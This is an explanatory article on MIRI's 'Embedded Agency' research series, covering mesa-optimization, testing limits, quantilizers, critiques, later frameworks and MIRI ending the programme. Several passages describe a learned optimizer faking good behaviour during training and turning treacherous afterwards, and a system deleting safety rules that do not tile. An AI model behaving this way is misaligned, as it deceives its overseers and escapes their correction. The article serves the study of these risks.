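An agent that wants to save the world may decide that it needs money and create a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent may then suggest plans that look like they only make money but would destroy the world to make even more. Ideally, the sub-agent would care about money only as a means of saving the world. But if it has to keep the whole goal in mind, the original agent has only built a second copy of itself and hasn't made the problem any smaller.

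Deliberately designed sub-agents are probably the easier case. The introduction's main open problem is how an optimizer can avoid creating, on purpose or by accident, other optimizers that work against it. Demski and Garrabrant suggest also studying restricted kinds of optimization, such as induction.

A search can create sub-agents by accident. Writing a program that searches for a good translation system is easier than writing the system yourself. If the problem is hard enough and the search is powerful enough, the system it finds may itself be an optimizer with its own objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which Garrabrant co-authored, introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for this. The original search is called the base optimizer. The 2020 revision of the series uses "mesa-optimizer" where the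 2018 version had "optimization daemon" or "inner optimizer".

The base optimizer keeps whatever does well on the examples it checks. A mesa-optimizer's objective therefore has to lead to good results on those examples, but it can differ from the base objective elsewhere. A base optimizer that selects for making pizza, for instance, may find a mesa-optimizer whose objective is kneading dough. Evolution is a real example, since it selects for reproduction but has produced people who want many other things. A capable enough mesa-optimizer might also infer that it is in training, behave well so that the base optimizer keeps it, and pursue its own objective once training ends.

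Demski added an example in 2020 to show how hard it would be to rule this out by testing. Suppose you need a program that prints only 1s, forever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. You can't understand the code, so you can only run it and watch. Some programs of length L print 1s for a long time and then a 0. Let BB(L) be the longest that any of these programs runs before its first 0. To be sure that a program of length L is safe, you would have to see it print BB(L) 1s. BB is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so as programs get longer, the test you need soon exceeds any limit you could work out in advance.

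The average case is not much better. There are 2^L programs of L bits, so even if all but one were easy to test, the average test would take about BB(L)/2^L steps, which still grows faster than any computable function. Allowing only programs that answer quickly, in the hope that a mesa-optimizer needs time to plot, doesn't remove the difficulty either, because a slightly longer program can delay its first 0 for much longer.

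The average is misleading, though, because a single program accounts for nearly all of it. A random 20-bit program has about a one-in-a-million chance of being that one. The example therefore proves that testing can't provide certainty, but not that hidden failures are likely. They would be more likely if the search tended to select programs that behave well only during tests, which is the worry about mesa-optimizers. Understanding the code would help, although no general method can tell for every program whether it will ever print a 0.

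Subsystem alignment is also connected to decision theory. An agent's parts determine what it does, so to imagine taking a different action, it may have to imagine its parts in an impossible arrangement. This is why program A had such trouble reasoning about taking the $10.

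## The 2019 paper, the 2020 revision and the response up to 2026

Demski and Garrabrant posted a paper version of the series on the preprint site arXiv on 25 February 2019, calling it an "informal survey" of the obstacles to a theory of embedded agents. Most of the text is lightly rewritten from the blog posts, but the conclusion is fuller and includes two points that Garrabrant first made in a comment thread: the series is a refactoring of MIRI's older agenda, and the work is more like science than engineering.

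### What Demski added in 2020

The text changed much more on 25 August 2020, when Demski expanded both the posts and the paper. He felt the old version often "gestured at an idea but didn't go far enough", according to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* (2020). Another revision of the paper followed on 6 October.

Some of the changes corrected the argument. The 2018 text called Bayesian estimates "the end of the story" for regressional Goodhart, the case where a proxy is merely imperfect. Demski removed this claim and pointed out that such estimates can be too hard to compute and that they depend on realizability.

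He also wrote a much fuller account of quantilizers, a proposed defence against extremal Goodhart. A quantilizer starts from a range of actions that people already trust, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from the fraction f with the highest proxy scores, rather than always taking the top-scoring action. No action can become more than 1/f times as likely as it was in the original range. If a human would do something disastrous once in 10,000 tries, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 would do it at most once in 1,000. This limit holds however bad the proxy is, but it helps only if the original range of actions is safe enough.

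In the decision theory part, Demski separated action counterfactuals (what would happen if I acted differently) from observation counterfactuals (what would have happened if I had seen something else). Alice's card game is about the second kind, because her reason for hiding a low card is the benefit she would have got if the card had been high. The 2018 text mentioned planning ahead and playing a strategic game as cases where an agent might know its own action in advance. Demski added the more general reason that any sufficiently smart agent with access to its own code can work out what it would do in given circumstances, which makes the five-and-ten problem harder to dismiss as contrived.

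A new section deals with treacherous turns, in which a system behaves well until training ends. One possible remedy is to fake the end of training repeatedly, so that the system can't tell which ending is real. Demski doubted that this would work, because machine learning usually aims for good average performance, and a treacherous system can save its one failure for when it would do the most damage. Telling the system which moments matter most would make things worse, because the remedy depends on the system not knowing.

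### The vote and the readers

In January 2020 LessWrong published the results of its first annual review, in which users voted on 75 posts from 2018. *Embedded Agents*, the introduction to the series, came first. *2018 Review* (2020) reports that only 59 of the 430 eligible voters took part, and that the median post got votes from 17 of them. A few strong votes could move a post about ten places, though the organizers thought the posts at the very top were very unlikely to have ended up much lower. "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated", an earlier post drawn by Demski, was the only one that nobody voted against.

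Readers mainly praised the explanation. One reviewer of *Embedded Agents* called it the "friendliest explanation" of MIRI's agenda, and another wrote that the series made them feel they understood MIRI's research for the first time. A third reader, who was researching a novel and had no technical background, found it easy to follow. These responses are good evidence that the series explained the research well, but much weaker evidence on the main point in dispute, which was whether the research would help anyone build safe AI.

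### What is the work for?

In the afterword, MIRI gave a practical reason for treating embedded agency as an intellectual puzzle. Researchers who think only about impact are tempted to rely on shaky assumptions to reach an answer, while researchers who follow their curiosity go back and check them.

To illustrate his comparison with science, Garrabrant quoted a story told by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Garrabrant had asked Hubinger how a fixed number of very simple robots could get through any maze. Hubinger thought of solutions, looked for counterexamples and repaired the solutions. Garrabrant's own method was to prove everything he could about the robots until one of the results was a solution. Garrabrant added that the story didn't quite capture his approach.

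Rob Bensinger of MIRI read the series differently. He thought the problems matter because they are failures in the current understanding of reasoning and choice. Embeddedness matters, in his view, because so many of the problems share it, which may be a clue that one deep insight would solve several at once. He warned that Garrabrant might disagree.

MIRI calls the intended result "deconfusion", which it defined in its November 2018 research update as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI used infinity as an example. In 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but today a student can learn concepts that remove the confusion.

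Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, tried to sort out the debate, using another name for agent foundations. They found four different arguments for the research:

- It produces some useful knowledge, whether or not it is the best use of researchers' time.
- It makes people less confused about agency, and aligning advanced AI is hopeless without that.
- It will lead to a theory precise enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up.
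- It will lead to a theory precise enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including one that nobody designed to be understandable.

The last is far more ambitious than the third because it is about all agents, not just one. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for it, although some critics seemed to think MIRI did.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had questioned the basis of such theories in the essay "Realism about rationality". It came out in September 2018, according to Issa Rice's wiki, so it was not a reply to the series. Ngo contrasted momentum, which physicists can define in a short equation, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can calculate it from a few simple traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness, and that MIRI's researchers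 treated it like momentum. The essay was divisive, and in the 2018 review one voter spent 465 of their 500 points voting against it.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, replied that biologists do study fitness with mathematical models. She also argued that a general theory can be simpler than any of the things it covers, just as a theory of planets is simpler than a full description of Earth. Another commenter was less sure, because better algorithms are often more complicated. For example, the fastest known methods for multiplying large matrices are much more complex than the one taught in school.

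Demski replied that he didn't believe in a "true rationality out there in the world" either. He worked on these questions because he was still confused, and thought AI safety looked hopeless while researchers were so confused about what they were trying to make safe. This is a better answer because it doesn't require Ngo to be wrong. Ngo later changed his mind dramatically and endorsed something close to the position the essay had criticized.

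However, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that an imprecise theory may help with things that depend on it directly, but its errors add up when people build one layer of ideas on another. He expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to support the design of real AI systems. Demski thought people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up.

Shah also suggested to Demski that MIRI's work made sense only if three things were true: that people can learn more about ideal agents, that this will help them build AI they understand better, and that it will happen soon enough to matter. Demski accepted the first, partly accepted the second and rejected the third. He was closer to another view Shah had offered, that the usual way of building AI is so unlikely to end well that even an improbable alternative is worth pursuing. So they disagreed mainly about how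 much time was left and how well other methods might work, and less about whether a theory was possible.

Daniel Dewey, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubted that even a precise theory would be useful. He pointed out that AIXI doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Nate Soares answered that MIRI expected the research to help in a general way with many kinds of failure, including ones nobody had thought of. This answer is coherent but hard to test, because no particular failure would count against it.

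Ngo also argued that work on machine learning can reduce confusion. MIRI answered that systems built on the principles of the time would still be too opaque to align, even if researchers made them much more robust. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, worried that this kind of research might speed up AI more than it helps with safety, and gave this as one reason he no longer worked on decision theory. MIRI took this risk seriously enough to check that logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it.

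### New frameworks, 2019 to 2021

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, argued in August 2019 that most of the problem reduces to abstraction. His post, "Embedded Agency via Abstraction", covers all four areas but starts from world-models. A street map leaves out nearly everything about a city, but people can still use it to answer questions about distance. Wentworth wanted a theory of which questions someone can answer with a small map, and how to translate those questions between the map and the world. He hoped the theory would extend to harder cases, including maps that change what they describe. For example, if a traffic map sends everyone down the quietest road, that road will fill up. Sending drivers down different roads at random could work better.

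He presented this as an intuition, without proof. A commenter doubted that the simple case would show how to handle the self-referential one, because a map that is part of the world has to be judged partly by its effects. Soares later reviewed Wentworth's technical work on abstraction and was not impressed.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing in 2020, deals with realizability. A hypothesis in this theory can leave part of the world undescribed by allowing a set of probabilities, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case. Suppose a hypothesis says only that the left button pays out between 30% and 90% of the time and the right button between 50% and 60%. The agent compares 30% with 50% and presses the right button. A Bayesian who thought every value in each range equally likely would compare 60% with 55% and press the left one. Emmy could use such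 hypotheses because they can be true without being complete, but she would have to act cautiously and would still need at least one that is true.

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (October 2020), Garrabrant returned to the question of where an agent ends and its environment begins, and objected that standard models take this division as given. A Cartesian frame is one way of making the division over a set of possible worlds, and the same set can have many frames. Each frame consists of a set A of things the agent might do, a set E of things the environment might do, and a rule that gives a world, a·e, for each pair (a, e).

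Suppose a walker may or may not carry an umbrella, and it may or may not rain. The walker controls whether they carry the umbrella, because one option guarantees it and another rules it out. They observe the rain only if they can make their action depend on it. In general, an agent observes a fact S if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing the first if S is true and the second if S is false. The walker therefore observes the rain if their options are "carry", "don't carry", "carry only if it rains" and "carry only if it's dry", but not if they have only the first two.

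It follows that no agent can both control and observe the same fact:

- Suppose an agent could do both with S. Then it has an option a that rules S out and an option b that guarantees S.
- Because it observes S, it also has an option c that gives the same result as a if S is true, and the same result as b if S is false.
- If it chooses c and S is true, the result is the same as with a, so S is false.
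- If it chooses c and S is false, the result is the same as with b, so S is true. Both cases are contradictory.

This is a small theorem about decision theory that doesn't rely on a fixed boundary around the agent. Later posts in *Cartesian Frames* cover subagents, which are relevant to subsystem alignment. But each frame still divides the world into an agent and an environment, and the theory doesn't specify which division Emmy should use or how she should reason with a small brain.

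Garrabrant's next project, finite factored sets, was about time and causation. *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, introduces it with an example from chess. My guess about your next move affects my move, which affects your next move, so the influence seems to run in a circle. Garrabrant wanted to describe such situations without assuming beliefs or agents at the start.

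Garrabrant describes the possibilities as combinations of independent factors, such as two coin flips. The history of a fact is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one fact comes before another if its history is part of the other's. The history of the first flip contains only that flip, while the history of "the two coins match" contains both, so the first flip comes before the match. This gives an order in time without assuming one, which could help with both decision theory and world-models, though it doesn't yet tell an agent how to act.

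### MIRI ends the programme

By the time the series came out, agent foundations was no longer MIRI's only major line of research. In its November 2018 update, MIRI described embedded agency as still a major focus, but also announced new work on software and on more transparent alternatives to the usual machine learning methods. It kept the details private. MIRI expected the new work to progress faster because good engineers could contribute, whereas agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

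In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop frontier AI development. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, still praised its work but no longer expected significant results soon enough. They now shared the doubt about timing that Shah had raised with Demski.

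A reader of the newsletter found this strange because, if MIRI wanted a long pause in AI development, people would need something to do with the extra time, and a pause was supposed to make this kind of research possible. MIRI had considered keeping the team as an independent group under its financial sponsorship but decided against it. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

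### Demski's work on trust

Demski has since concentrated on robust delegation. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) he proposed to study "tiling", which concerns the properties that survive when agents modify themselves or build successors. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them, and whose successor has them, will never make a change that removes them. Given the chance, a system would delete a safety rule that doesn't tile. Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else still working on the problem.

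Demski has given up requiring an agent to prove that each of its successor's actions is safe, the approach that led to the Löbian obstacle. He now prefers to show that a system is safe overall, using probabilities. Reflective oracles let agents reason about each other in this way, but only if each can look ahead to what the other will do, which isn't possible with a smarter agent. He therefore uses logical induction, which assumes limited computing power. A colleague had produced one limited tiling result of this kind, and Demski hoped to improve on it. He also thought infra-Bayesianism could help to make strategies like quantilization tile.

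Demski's page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a more recent version. One logical inductor represents the progress of human science and another the progress of AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second. Demski has given less priority to perfecting decision theory so that he can model something closer to what happens at AI companies. In *Understanding Trust* (January 2026), he reported that he had also written up ideas for machine-learning research and that someone was interested in trying experiments based on them, but the main question is still open.

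Others have kept the wider field going without MIRI. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*. Demski now works at AFFINE, which held an event for thirty fellows in the Czech Republic. Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, a funding proposal, lists Demski and Ngo among the mentors.

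### Reinforcement learning from inside the world

In late 2025 the series also began to influence formal work on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents predict their own actions as well as what happens in the world, cited the series as the source of the shift they wanted to make. They were interested in groups of agents that learn about one another, where an agent's own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

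The prisoner's dilemma shows that this matters even without exact copies. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperation is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will always defect.

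Meulemans and colleagues proved that their agents settle into a state where each does approximately the best it can, given its own beliefs about how its choices and the others' are connected. The agents don't need to read each other's code, because a preference for simple hypotheses already favours universes with similar agents, which have shorter descriptions. This is progress on decision theory and on modelling a world that contains the agent. But the proof assumes realizability, and Emmy couldn't run the version that covers all computable universes, because it needs reflective oracles.

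*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) started from Emmy's size instead. Experiments on agents that must keep learning often limit the agent artificially, for example by restricting its memory. The paper made the agent part of the computation that runs its world. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any program, so a finite region of it could be an agent, and the world would be bigger than the agent whatever the agent's size.

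They gave the agent a goal called interactivity, which rewards future behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past. An agent scores badly if it repeats one action, because that is too simple, or if it acts at random, because past experience doesn't help to predict what it will do. The agent has to keep learning to keep scoring well, and they proved that its capacity limits its score. In a synthetic test, standard deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity. Simpler "linear" networks, whose layers only add and scale their inputs, did better as they got larger.

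These agents are small in the way Emmy is, but the main proof assumes that the cells around the agent serve exactly as its input. Under that assumption, the agent is equivalent to one that exchanges observations and actions with a separate environment, which Emmy doesn't have. Interactivity is also a goal about the agent's own behaviour, so the result doesn't show how a small agent could pursue a goal in the world outside it.
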